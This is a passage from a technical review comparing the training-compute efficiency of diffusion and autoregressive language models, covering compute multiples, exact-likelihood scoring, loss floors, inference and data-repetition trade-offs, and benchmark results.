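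In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) directly compared four families, training them on SlimPajama with the same tokenizer, batch size and type of transformer. They used five budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs and counted compute with software instead of the 6ND rule. Masked diffusion again needed about 16 times the compute of the autoregressive family. The multiple fell to about 14 when they stopped dividing the loss by t during training. When t is 0.001, a text of 2,048 tokens has about two hidden tokens, and each is weighted by 1,000, so the original loss varies widely between batches. Giving all hidden tokens equal weight removes this noise. They still evaluated the models with the proper bound.

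The paper's abstract and introduction conflict on the size of this improvement. According to the abstract, the new loss makes masked diffusion about 12% more efficient. According to the introduction, it reduces the multiple "to within about 12% of AR", which taken literally means a multiple near 1.12. None of the paper's tables lists the multiples, but the results section states that the multiple fell from 16 to 14 and describes this as the 12% improvement. The abstract is therefore right, and the autoregressive models were still about 14 times as efficient.

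Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) had reached a different conclusion about the loss in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*. In their tests, equal weights gave faster early progress, but training on the bound gave better final performance. The 12% saving may therefore depend on how long the models train.

In May 2026, Yang and colleagues applied the same procedure to continuous diffusion. They rebuilt Plaid with a modern transformer as RePlaid and measured a compute multiple of about 20. The best version uses self-conditioning, which gives the model its previous prediction of the clean text as an extra input. This adds about 8% to the compute per step, so they shortened the runs. Their repeats of the masked and uniform experiments closely matched the earlier results.

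| Diffusion family | Multiple, Sahoo and colleagues | Multiple, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Masked, trained on the bound | 16 | |
| Masked, equal weights | 14 | 14 |
| Uniform-state (Duo) | 23 | 22 |
| Continuous (RePlaid), with self-conditioning | | 20 |
| Continuous (RePlaid), without | | 27 |
| Masked with one-way attention (Eso-LM) | 32 | |

The agreement is reassuring, particularly since the two papers state different peak learning rates, 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. But neither team tuned the rate for each family. The fall from 64 to 20 also doesn't measure how much continuous diffusion improved, because the data, architecture and autoregressive baseline changed too. The ranking of the diffusion families is less certain than it looks in the table. Each type of noise has its own bound, and Sahoo and colleagues warn that one may be looser than another, so part of the difference between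 14 and 23 could come from the bounds.

### Ten variants and an exact likelihood

All these multiples compare a bound on the loss for diffusion with an exact loss for autoregression. They also come from models that apply diffusion to the whole text at once, whereas most large diffusion models now work through the text in blocks. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) changed both in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. They trained about 1,700 models of ten variants at the same five budgets: an autoregressive model, full-text masked diffusion, and two block designs, each with blocks of 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens.

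Fixing the order in which the model reveals tokens allows its exact likelihood to be computed. At each step, the model reveals the position where it is most confident, as diffusion samplers commonly do. To score a real text, the software follows this rule but fills in the true token each time, then multiplies the probabilities the model gave those tokens. The next position depends only on what is already visible, so the probabilities of all possible texts add up to one, as they do for an autoregressive model. Scoring this way is slow, taking 8,384 GPU hours for full-text diffusion, compared with 2,393 for training the models.

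A block diffusion model generates blocks from left to right and uses masked diffusion inside each block. Training requires a clean copy of the earlier text and a noised copy of the block, so a single network has to process every text twice. An encoder–decoder design avoids this by splitting the layers between an encoder, which processes the clean text, and a decoder, which restores the noised blocks using the encoder's output.

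Because the designs do different amounts of work per token, Wang, He and colleagues counted each one's operations separately. For N non-embedding parameters, l layers of width d, texts of n tokens, blocks of b tokens and a vocabulary of V, the training FLOPs per token are

autoregressive: 6N + 6dl(n + 1) + 6dV,

full-text diffusion: 6N + 12dln + 6dV,

block diffusion, one network: 12N + 12dl(n + b) + 6dV.

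The middle term is attention and the last is the output layer. The next table applies the counts to a model with 472 million parameters, 18 layers and a width of 1,280. The encoder–decoder row assumes that each part has half the layers. It also includes the extra parameters that connect the two parts.

| Variant | FLOPs per token | Share spent on attention | Tokens for 10²⁰ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
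| Autoregressive | 3.4 × 10⁹ | 8% | 30 billion |
| Full-text diffusion | 3.6 × 10⁹ | 16% | 27 billion |
| Block diffusion, 32 tokens | 6.5 × 10⁹ | 9% | 15 billion |
| Encoder–decoder, 32 tokens | 3.7 × 10⁹ | 8% | 27 billion |

With the 6ND rule, every variant would have received 35 billion tokens, more than twice what block diffusion can afford.

The compute multiples at 10²⁰ FLOPs were as follows.

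| Block size | One network, bound | One network, exact | Encoder–decoder, bound | Encoder–decoder, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 17.8 | 12.8 | | |
| 32 | 16.5 | 9.6 | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 13.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

With the old measure and the old design, the compute multiple is 17.8, close to the original 16. Exact scoring of the same trained models lowers it to 12.8. Block diffusion with 32-token blocks then lowers it to 9.6, even though the network processes about half as much text, and the encoder–decoder design lowers it to 7.8.

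The credit each change gets depends on the order in which the changes are made. Switching from full-text diffusion to blocks of 32 removes a quarter of the compute when measured exactly, but only lowers the multiple from 17.8 to 16.5 when measured with the bound.

The exact likelihood describes a model that always uses its own confidence to choose the order in which it reveals tokens, while the usual bound applies to a quantity averaged over random orders. The exact likelihood is therefore not a tighter estimate of that quantity, and the exact loss can even be higher than the bound. A full-text model with 336 million parameters, too large for its budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, had an exact loss of 3.622 nats and a bound of 3.616. The exact likelihood better matches how people use these models, but only when the models reveal one token at a time. A model that fills several gaps in one step, which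 is the main attraction of diffusion, generates text from a different distribution.

### Reproducing a multiple

The fitted frontiers are simple enough to check by hand. For the autoregressive family and the encoder–decoder with blocks of 32 they are

L = 40.95 × C^−0.0618 and L = 47.79 × C^−0.0624.

At 10²⁰ FLOPs the second gives 2.700 nats. Solving the first for that loss gives

C = (40.95/2.700)^(1/0.0618) ≈ 1.28 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs,

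and 10²⁰ divided by 1.28 × 10¹⁹ is 7.8. The same calculation gives 12.7 for full-text diffusion, close to the published 12.8, and 2.8 for the encoder–decoder with blocks of 4, where the published value is 3.0. The small differences arise because Wang, He and colleagues start from the measured optimum at 10²⁰ FLOPs instead of the fitted one, and because the printed coefficients are rounded.

This calculation uses the autoregressive curve only between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOPs, where there are runs to support it. The one exception is the bound-based multiple of 17.8, which uses a point just below that range, at 5.6 × 10¹⁸. Nie and colleagues instead extended the diffusion curve until it reached the autoregressive loss, which for full-text diffusion means extrapolating to about ten times the largest budget. On the new data, their method gives a multiple of 10.5 instead of 12.8 for full-text diffusion,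 and 16.5 instead of 17.8 when scored with the bound. The choice of method matters less for the encoder–decoder models, where the multiple with blocks of 32 is 7.4 instead of 7.8.

### The held-out budget

Wang, He and colleagues tested the fits by training three of the variants at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, three times the largest budget used for fitting.

| Variant | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Predicted gap to autoregressive | Measured gap |
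|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 2.223 | 2.247 | | |
| Encoder–decoder, 16 tokens | 2.480 | 2.508 | 0.257 | 0.262 |
| Encoder–decoder, 32 tokens | 2.517 | 2.544 | 0.294 | 0.297 |

Every loss was about 1.1% higher than the power laws predicted, but because the errors were nearly equal, the predicted gaps between variants were almost exactly right. Wang, He and colleagues conclude that the comparison still holds even though the power laws are slightly wrong.

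That is true of the gap in nats, but the gap in compute seems to have widened. Using the autoregressive law to convert the measured held-out losses to compute, again within its fitted range, gives multiples of about 8.9 for blocks of 32 and 7.1 for blocks of 16, up from 7.8 and 6.3 at 10²⁰ FLOPs. If the compute multiple had stayed constant, the loss gap would have shrunk more than the experiment shows. But the increase is only about 14%, and the fitted laws miss individual losses by up to 0.5%, enough to change a multiple by 8%, so two held-out points can't settle whether the compute gap widened.

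The power laws probably mispredicted the loss at the held-out budget because they include no irreducible loss. When Wang, He and colleagues refitted the data with a shared floor of 1.5 nats, the errors at that budget almost disappeared. In that fit, loss above the floor falls as C^−0.147 for the autoregressive family and as C^−0.131 for the diffusion encoder–decoder with blocks of 16. The compute multiple that the encoder–decoder needs to match the autoregressive family would therefore grow by about 28% with every tenfold increase in compute, whereas under the pure power laws it would shrink by about 6%. The five fitted budgets don't determine the floor, so it is unclear whether diffusion catches up or falls further behind at the scale of commercial models.

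Other teams disagree about the loss floor too. Ni and colleagues fitted a floor of 2.41 nats for masked diffusion and contrasted it with the 1.69 nats that Hoffmann and colleagues found for autoregressive models. If both numbers were real limits, no amount of compute would let diffusion match a good autoregressive model. Von Rütte and colleagues expect that diffusion has the lower floor and could overtake autoregressive models at very large scale. Neither argument is strong evidence, because both compare diffusion models with autoregressive models trained on different text.

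### How far to trust the lower multiples

Each configuration in the October 2026 study had only one run, and the losses for full-text diffusion are visibly noisy. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the models with 472, 666, 944 and 1,233 million parameters had losses of 2.800, 2.801, 2.776 and 2.818 nats, which do not form a smooth curve. A shift of 0.025 nats at this level is equivalent to about 15% of the compute. Fitting a parabola averages out some of this noise, but a difference between compute multiples of 12.8 and 11 would mean little.

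All variants also use Nie and colleagues' learning rate and batch size of about 524,000 tokens. This keeps the results comparable with the original multiple of 16, but nobody knows which family benefits more from these settings. Porian and colleagues found that a batch of that size works poorly for small autoregressive models. Von Rütte and colleagues found that the best batch size for diffusion grows almost in proportion to the number of training tokens, with no sign of a limit at a million tokens. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since a multiple of 7.8 corresponds to a 13.5% difference in loss, though it could easily change the multiple by a few tens of percent.

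The encoder–decoder models did receive some tuning that the others had no need of. Wang, He and colleagues tried many ways of dividing the layers at every size and budget, and kept the best result, which took between 270 and 539 runs per block size, compared with 43 for the autoregressive family. The best share for the decoder was about

0.556 + 0.043 × log₂ b,

or 77% of the layers for blocks of 32. Picking the best of many noisy runs lowers the reported loss a little. The effect is probably small, because splits near the best one usually differ by less than 0.005 nats, or about 3% of the compute.

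As the blocks shrink, the model generates more of the text from left to right. With blocks of one token, it would predict each token from the clean text before it, which is autoregression. The multiple therefore falls from 7.8 to 3.0 partly because less diffusion remains in the model. A model with blocks of 4 also gives up much of the potential speed, because it can fill at most four positions in one pass. Wang, He and colleagues treat blocks of 8 to 32 as the main cases, with multiples between 4.6 and 7.8, and blocks of 4 as a reference point.

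The multiple also depends on using loss as the measure. On eight multiple-choice and word-completion tests, the best models at 10²⁰ FLOPs averaged 44.5% for autoregression, 42.3% for the encoder–decoder with blocks of 4, 41.5% with blocks of 32, and 40.9% for full-text diffusion, the same order as their losses. But the autoregressive family averaged 40.5% at 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and 41.8% at 6 × 10¹⁹, so full-text diffusion needed only about 2.7 times the compute for the same accuracy, not 12.8. At 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs the two were nearly level, at 36.3% and 36.5%. Models this small score not far above chance on several of the tests, which narrows the differences between them, so 2.7 is no better than 12.8 as a general figure.

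### Different optimal sizes, and LLaDA's allocation

In the studies that trained both families on the same data, diffusion models did best with fewer parameters and more tokens than autoregressive models at the same compute. Sahoo and colleagues found that the best masked and uniform models were about half the size of the best autoregressive model. Yang and colleagues found that the best continuous model was less than a third of the autoregressive size. For the held-out budget of 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, Wang, He and colleagues bracketed the predicted optimum with autoregressive models of 1.7, 2.1 and 2.7 billion parameters, while their encoder–decoder models had 0.83, 0.94 and 1.23 billion.

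Training the encoder–decoder at the autoregressive model's size would therefore have widened the gap. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the encoder–decoder with blocks of 32 had its lowest loss, 2.703 nats, at 472 million parameters. At 944 million, the middle of the autoregressive grid, its loss was 2.728, a compute penalty of about 1.16. At 1.23 billion, its loss was 2.762, a penalty of about 1.4, which would have raised the compute multiple from 7.8 to 11.

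Ni and colleagues studied the allocation for masked diffusion in most detail, with nine budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOPs and models of up to 11 billion parameters. Their isoFLOP fits are

N = 0.0216 × C^0.514 and D = 7.7 × C^0.486.

They applied the fits to LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters that another group had trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, using about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOPs. According to the fits, the best use of that compute would have been 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens.

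Ni and colleagues call LLaDA severely over-trained, but the choice wasted little compute. They also fitted a loss surface,

L = 2.413 + 798.6/N^0.379 + 4604.9/D^0.378,

which places the optimum at about 13 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. On this surface LLaDA's loss is only 0.004 nats above the minimum, and its compute penalty is 1.09. Taking 15 billion as the true optimum raises the penalty to about 1.16. In exchange, LLaDA's developers got a model with about half the parameters, which takes less compute to run.

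Studies disagree about the compute-optimal model size for masked diffusion. Von Rütte and colleagues found that it grows as C^0.566, an exponent higher than in Ni and colleagues' fit but lower than the value of about 0.63 implied by Nie and colleagues' plots. They also concluded that diffusion needs larger models than autoregression, the reverse of what the direct comparisons found. Their autoregressive figures came from earlier papers with other data and settings, so the direct comparisons are more convincing on this point. But of these teams, only von Rütte and colleagues tuned the batch size at every scale, and no one has yet done so in a direct comparison of both families.

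### The OpenWebText setup

Many diffusion papers include no scaling experiment. They report the perplexity of one model with about 100 million parameters, trained on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and compare it with published results. In the setup Yang and colleagues describe, each of the million training steps uses 512 texts of 1,024 tokens, for a total of 524 billion tokens, or about 5,000 per parameter.

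| Model | Perplexity after 250,000 steps | Perplexity after 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| RePlaid, with self-conditioning | 24.9 | 22.1 |
| Masked diffusion, equal weights | 25.0 | 23.1 |
| Uniform-state diffusion (Duo) | 27.1 | 25.2 |

RePlaid beats masked diffusion on this test, but masked diffusion is ahead on the compute-optimal frontiers, where its multiple is 14 and RePlaid's is 20. Both results are sound. They differ because continuous diffusion does best with smaller models, so fixing the size at 100 million parameters and training for a very long time favours RePlaid. In Yang and colleagues' scaling runs, the two families have equal losses at a given size when RePlaid is trained with about 3.1 times the compute for which that size is optimal, and RePlaid has the lower loss with more compute than that.

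The setup also favors diffusion in general. By the 6ND rule, a full run takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. At that budget, Wang, He and colleagues' results suggest an optimum of about 2 billion parameters for an autoregressive model and 0.9 billion for an encoder–decoder diffusion model. A model with 100 million parameters is about 20 times too small in the first case and 9 times in the second. The autoregressive model almost stops improving after a quarter of the run. Over the last 750,000 steps, its loss falls by less than 0.02 nats, while masked diffusion's falls by about 0.08. Training for twice as long would narrow the gap again without changing either family's frontier.

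The test remains useful for checking whether a change to one design helps when size and training length stay the same. Yang and colleagues used it to find out which parts of RePlaid matter, and perplexity rose from 22.1 to 39.4 when they replaced the learned token embeddings with fixed random ones. The test also suits anyone who wants a small model and has the compute to train it far past its compute-optimal point. It can't give a compute multiple, because that requires several sizes and budgets for each family, and this setup has only one size.

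## When training compute is not the budget that matters

Resources other than training compute can limit a developer. *How to scale your HEP ML models* notes that the budget in its formal comparison, Q_max, can also be GPU-hours, energy or the number of distinct training examples. Changing the resource changes each family's best configuration and can change which family performs best.

### Compute spent on using the model

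A popular model can use more compute answering requests than it used in training. Each token it reads or writes takes one forward pass, or about 2N FLOPs. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, therefore fix a target loss ℓ and minimise

6ND + 2N·D_inf, subject to L(N, D) = ℓ,

where D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process over its lifetime, counting both requests and answers. They solve this numerically because it has no closed-form solution, but the tangency condition shows which way the optimum moves. Adding 1% to N raises the total by 1%. Adding 1% to D raises it by less, because the compute for use stays the same. At the optimum,

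αA/N^α = (βB/D^β)·(1 + D_inf/(3D)).

Heavier use makes the bracket larger, which raises the best model's size term and lowers its training term, so the best model is smaller and trained on more data. Suppose a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and expects 10 trillion tokens of use. According to Sardana and colleagues, a model with 13.6 billion parameters trained on 2.84 times the data would reach the same loss with 28% less total compute. These figures are approximate because they rely on Hoffmann and colleagues' original rounded coefficients.

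The same calculation can change how the families rank. The table below compares X and Y at a loss of 2.0 nats with an invented family, Z. Z reaches any loss that X can reach, using 50% more parameters than X and half as many tokens.

| Family | Best configuration for training alone | Training compute (FLOPs) | Best configuration for 10 trillion tokens of use | Training and use (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
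| X | 47 billion parameters, 880 billion tokens | 2.5 × 10²³ | 20 billion parameters, 3.0 trillion tokens | 7.6 × 10²³ |
| Y | 9.4 billion parameters, 3.5 trillion tokens | 2.0 × 10²³ | 5.6 billion parameters, 6.6 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| Z | 70 billion parameters, 440 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10²³ | 26 billion parameters, 2.2 trillion tokens | 8.5 × 10²³ |

Z takes the least compute to train, but the most once inference is included. Its total compute exceeds X's after about 3 trillion inference tokens. X needs 1.25 times as much compute as Y for training alone and 2.3 times as much for training and inference together. The combined ratio approaches 5 as inference grows, because Y needs only a fifth as many parameters as X.

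The method depends on the loss formula holding far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling even at the highest ratio. But formulas fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimated how much extra tokens would help, so a developer using one would choose too small a model.

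*Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) objects that the calculation requires an estimate of how many tokens a model will generate in its lifetime. Sardana and colleagues acknowledge that developers would need this forecast before training. They also assume that models with equal loss receive equal demand, although a smaller model responds faster and may attract more demand.

A model can also make many attempts at one problem. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) sets separate limits on compute for training, 6ND, and for k attempts, 2Nk. The compute for one forward pass through a 70-billion-parameter model gives a 1-billion-parameter model 70 attempts. If the smaller model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The benefit of more attempts depends on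 how p varies between problems, and a model that always solves half of them and never solves the rest gains nothing.

Roberts and colleagues fitted this trade-off to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters, using one formula for loss and another for accuracy. Both formulas predicted the best results from much smaller models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained models in that range, which did better than the usual compute-optimal ones at equal inference budgets, and the advantage remained after fine-tuning. The measure counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so it is most relevant where users can check answers, for example by running code.

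### Speed against quality

Inference FLOPs are a poor guide to speed when a chip spends most of its time reading parameters from memory. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Autoregressive generation uses each parameter it reads for only one new token per text, so much of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused. A block diffusion model can use each parameter for a whole block at once. Wang, He and colleagues chose their block sizes with this in mind. With eight texts and blocks of 32 tokens, each parameter read is used for up to 256 tokens, close to what the chip can handle.

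Sahoo and colleagues measured the resulting trade-off between speed and quality. They generated 1,000 texts with each family's compute-optimal model at each of their five budgets, varying the number of sampling steps. They scored quality by the texts' perplexity under Llama-2, an autoregressive model with 7 billion parameters. They then found the highest speed at which each family could reach a given quality.

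| Throughput (tokens per second) | Family with the best quality | Training compute multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | Autoregressive | 1 |
| 200 to 400 | Uniform-state diffusion (Duo) | 23 |
| 400 to 600 | Masked diffusion with one-way attention (Eso-LM) | 32 |
| Above 600 | Uniform-state diffusion (Duo) | 23 |

Ordinary masked diffusion has the lowest compute multiple of the three diffusion families, at 14, but it is not the best family at any speed. Duo can revise tokens it has already filled in, so it needs fewer steps to produce reasonable text. Eso-LM can store and reuse its calculations for earlier tokens, which ordinary masked diffusion cannot do because every token attends to the whole text.

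The quality score measures only how predictable a text is to Llama-2, and repetitive text is easy to predict. Sahoo and colleagues checked for repetition by measuring diversity, which was similar across families but slightly lower for Duo. The speeds come from running the largest batch that fits on one H100. In another test, they ran 1.7-billion-parameter models on one problem at a time, generating one token per step. All four families produced about 25 tokens per second, so diffusion had no speed advantage.

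### Repeated data

Most of the experiments described so far use each training token once. When the text runs out, longer training has to repeat it, and each repeat teaches the model less because it has already learned part of what the text contains. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* describes this loss of value by replacing D in the loss formula with an effective number of tokens,

D′ = U + U·R_D·(1 − e^(−(n−1)/R_D)),

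where U is the number of unique tokens and n is the number of passes over them. The repetition constant, R_D, sets how quickly repeats lose value. Early repeats count almost as much as new text, but D′ can never exceed (1 + R_D)·U.

This bends the isoloss curves upwards, most of all for small models, which need the most tokens. Suppose family X has 300 billion unique tokens and an R_D of 15. To reach 2.0 nats, a 47-billion-parameter model has to process about 5% more tokens than it would with fresh text. A 20-billion-parameter model has to process nearly 50% more, in about 15 passes. Models below about 16 billion parameters can't reach that loss however long they train, whereas with unlimited fresh text the limit was 6.9 billion. (The full method also discounts parameters in models that are large for their data, which this example leaves out.)

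Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, used the formula to compare masked diffusion with autoregression. They trained 100 models of each kind, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens for up to 800 passes. With 100 million unique tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 nats after 50 passes, and further training made autoregressive models worse. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 nats after 500 passes and was still improving. The diffusion figure is an upper bound, so the true loss may be lower.

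The fitted repetition constant for diffusion is about 500. Prabhudesai and colleagues compare it with the value of 15 that *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found for autoregressive models, a difference of about a factor of 33. Their own autoregressive runs give about 31, which reduces the factor to about 16. The formula also fits the autoregressive runs less well than the diffusion runs, probably because it cannot represent a loss that rises with more passes over the data.

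They calculate that diffusion catches up at a training compute of

C ≈ 190 × U^2.174.

For 100 million unique tokens, the crossover is at about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and doubling the unique tokens multiplies that compute by 4.5. For a trillion unique tokens, the formula gives about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, some 600 times the compute used for the largest Llama 3 model. This figure is extrapolated from datasets ten thousand times smaller, so the crossover is better established for scarce data than for web-scale training.

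Diffusion's advantage seems to come from predicting tokens in many different orders. When Prabhudesai and colleagues trained an autoregressive model on 16 orderings of each text instead of one, its loss after 100 passes over the data came close to diffusion's. Hiding some of the input or randomly dropping attention connections did not help.

Part of the advantage may also come from how the autoregressive models were trained. In *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues fixed the data at 200 million tokens and placed no limit on compute. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, their autoregressive models overfitted and the best loss was about 3.75 nats. Larger models needed a weight decay about 30 times stronger. When they tuned weight decay separately for each model size, loss fell steadily as models grew, towards a fitted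 limit of 3.43 nats. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained models lowered the limit to 3.17 nats.

Prabhudesai and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 for both families. They say that their settings may slightly favour autoregression, since earlier researchers had tuned them for that family. But Kim and colleagues show that such settings can work poorly when a model is trained for many passes over little data. Stronger regularisation could therefore move the crossover to a higher budget. The size of that shift is unknown, because Kim and colleagues used different text and trained no diffusion models.

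### A loss surface with a largest useful model

In the standard formula, a larger model always has a lower loss at the same number of training tokens. *Practical Scaling Laws* adds a term for overfitting. With D still counting all tokens processed and U only the unique ones, the formula is

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c·N^γ/U^δ.

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, about 10.4 nats for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The last part of h grows with model size and shrinks with unique data, and no amount of further training reduces it. Even with unlimited compute, the best model size is therefore finite:

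N = [αa·U^δ/(γc)]^(1/(α+γ)).

On a plot of training tokens against model size, an isoloss curve now rises on both sides, because a model that is too small lacks the capacity to reach the loss and one that is too large overfits. *Practical Scaling Laws* tested its formula on nine sets of runs by predicting held-out losses at higher compute or with more data. The formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 comparisons with earlier formulas.

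The largest useful model depends on the training recipe as well as the data. *Practical Scaling Laws* fits each surface to one recipe, whereas Kim and colleagues changed the weight decay with model size, and their loss kept falling up to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens. Their results need not contradict a finite best size under a single recipe. A comparison of families on limited data has to tune regularisation for each family.

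Putting a price on data combines both limits into one budget. In an illustrative calculation in *Practical Scaling Laws*, the best choice when data is free is a 5.2-billion-parameter model trained for one pass over 320 billion examples. If each example costs as much as 10¹³ FLOPs, the best choice for the same budget is a 210-million-parameter model trained for 1,250 passes over 860 million examples. The overfitting coefficients are invented, so only the direction of the change is informative.

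### GPU-hours

Developers usually pay for chips by the hour, and equal FLOPs can take very different amounts of time. *How to scale your HEP ML models* measured training speed on Nvidia H200 chips at several depths and batch sizes. Deeper networks took more GPU-hours per FLOP than shallower ones with the same number of parameters. Small models with small batches reached only a fraction of the chip's peak speed. Larger batches increased the speed until the chip's arithmetic became the limit. A network shallower than the compute-optimal one can therefore train in less time at equal compute, even if its loss is higher.

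For the jet classifiers with about 6.7 million parameters, adding all four auxiliary tasks lowered the classification loss for a given number of jets but raised the time per jet from 73 to 101 microseconds. The benefit was therefore smaller per GPU-hour than per jet.

Converting a compute multiple into GPU-hours requires only the speed of each family. If X performs v times as many FLOPs per GPU-hour as Y, then

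GPU-hour multiple = compute multiple / v.

X needs 1.25 times Y's compute, so it would train in less time than Y if it performed operations more than 25% faster. Software alone can make that much difference. When the physicists trained the same model with and without a compiler that optimises its operations, the compiled version completed 1.7 times as many training steps per GPU-hour, with the same loss at each step. If only X used the compiler and the families otherwise ran equally fast, Y would need 1.36 times X's GPU-hours.

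### Whether equal loss means equal ability

Loss predicts ability well within one model family. Sardana and colleagues tested their 47 models on a broad set of tasks and found that average accuracy followed loss closely, even though training length varied enormously. The evidence is mixed for comparisons between families.

Wang, He and colleagues excluded three benchmarks on which results were indistinguishable from chance or noise. On the remaining eight, the five variants they plotted ranked the same by average accuracy as by loss at the three largest budgets. At the two smallest, the rankings differed only within the noise. However, each model's answers were selected by the probability it assigned to each option, so these tests measure something close to the loss.

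Sahoo and colleagues also tested generated answers. They trained four models with 1.7 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens each, then fine-tuned them on 385,000 worked examples for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table compares the models' accuracy on GSM8K with their accuracy on two of the six multiple-choice tests used before fine-tuning.

| Family | ARC-Easy (science questions) | PIQA (physical common sense) | GSM8K after fine-tuning |
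|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 72.7% | 78.1% | 62.9% |
| Uniform-state diffusion (Duo) | 53.4% | 62.7% | 65.8% |
| Masked diffusion | 50.5% | 62.2% | 58.8% |
| Masked with one-way attention (Eso-LM) | 46.0% | 55.6% | 33.4% |

The autoregressive model was best on all six multiple-choice tests, but Duo was best on GSM8K. With 1,319 problems, Duo's 2.9-point lead over the autoregressive model is about one and a half standard errors, which is weak evidence that Duo is better at mathematics. There is stronger evidence that Duo's large disadvantage in loss and multiple-choice accuracy did not carry over to GSM8K. Duo's seven-point lead over masked diffusion is harder to attribute to chance.

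These models were also far from compute-optimal. Their shared configuration, with more than 1,200 tokens per parameter, probably favours diffusion, which does best with smaller models and more tokens. The GSM8K result therefore shows that ranking families by loss can be wrong for a particular use, but not which family gains more mathematical ability from a given amount of training compute.

### The case for training compute

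One argument for keeping training compute as the standard is that it doesn't depend on hardware. The compiler experiment supports this, because GPU-hours changed by a factor of 1.7 while loss for a given number of FLOPs stayed the same. Anyone who knows a model's dimensions and token count can calculate its training FLOPs years later, whereas a throughput figure applies only to one chip, batch size and software version. Training compute also allows comparison across studies, such as the two that found a multiple of 14 for masked diffusion.

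Readers can still use a study that compares models at equal training compute to answer other questions. If it includes the fitted loss surface as well as the frontier, they can add the compute for their own forecast of use to the training compute, as in the table for X, Y and Z. They can also convert FLOPs into GPU-hours with speeds measured on their own hardware. Separate experiments are needed to find how many sampling steps a diffusion model needs for acceptable text, which affects its speed, and to measure the value of repeated data, which requires runs with several passes.
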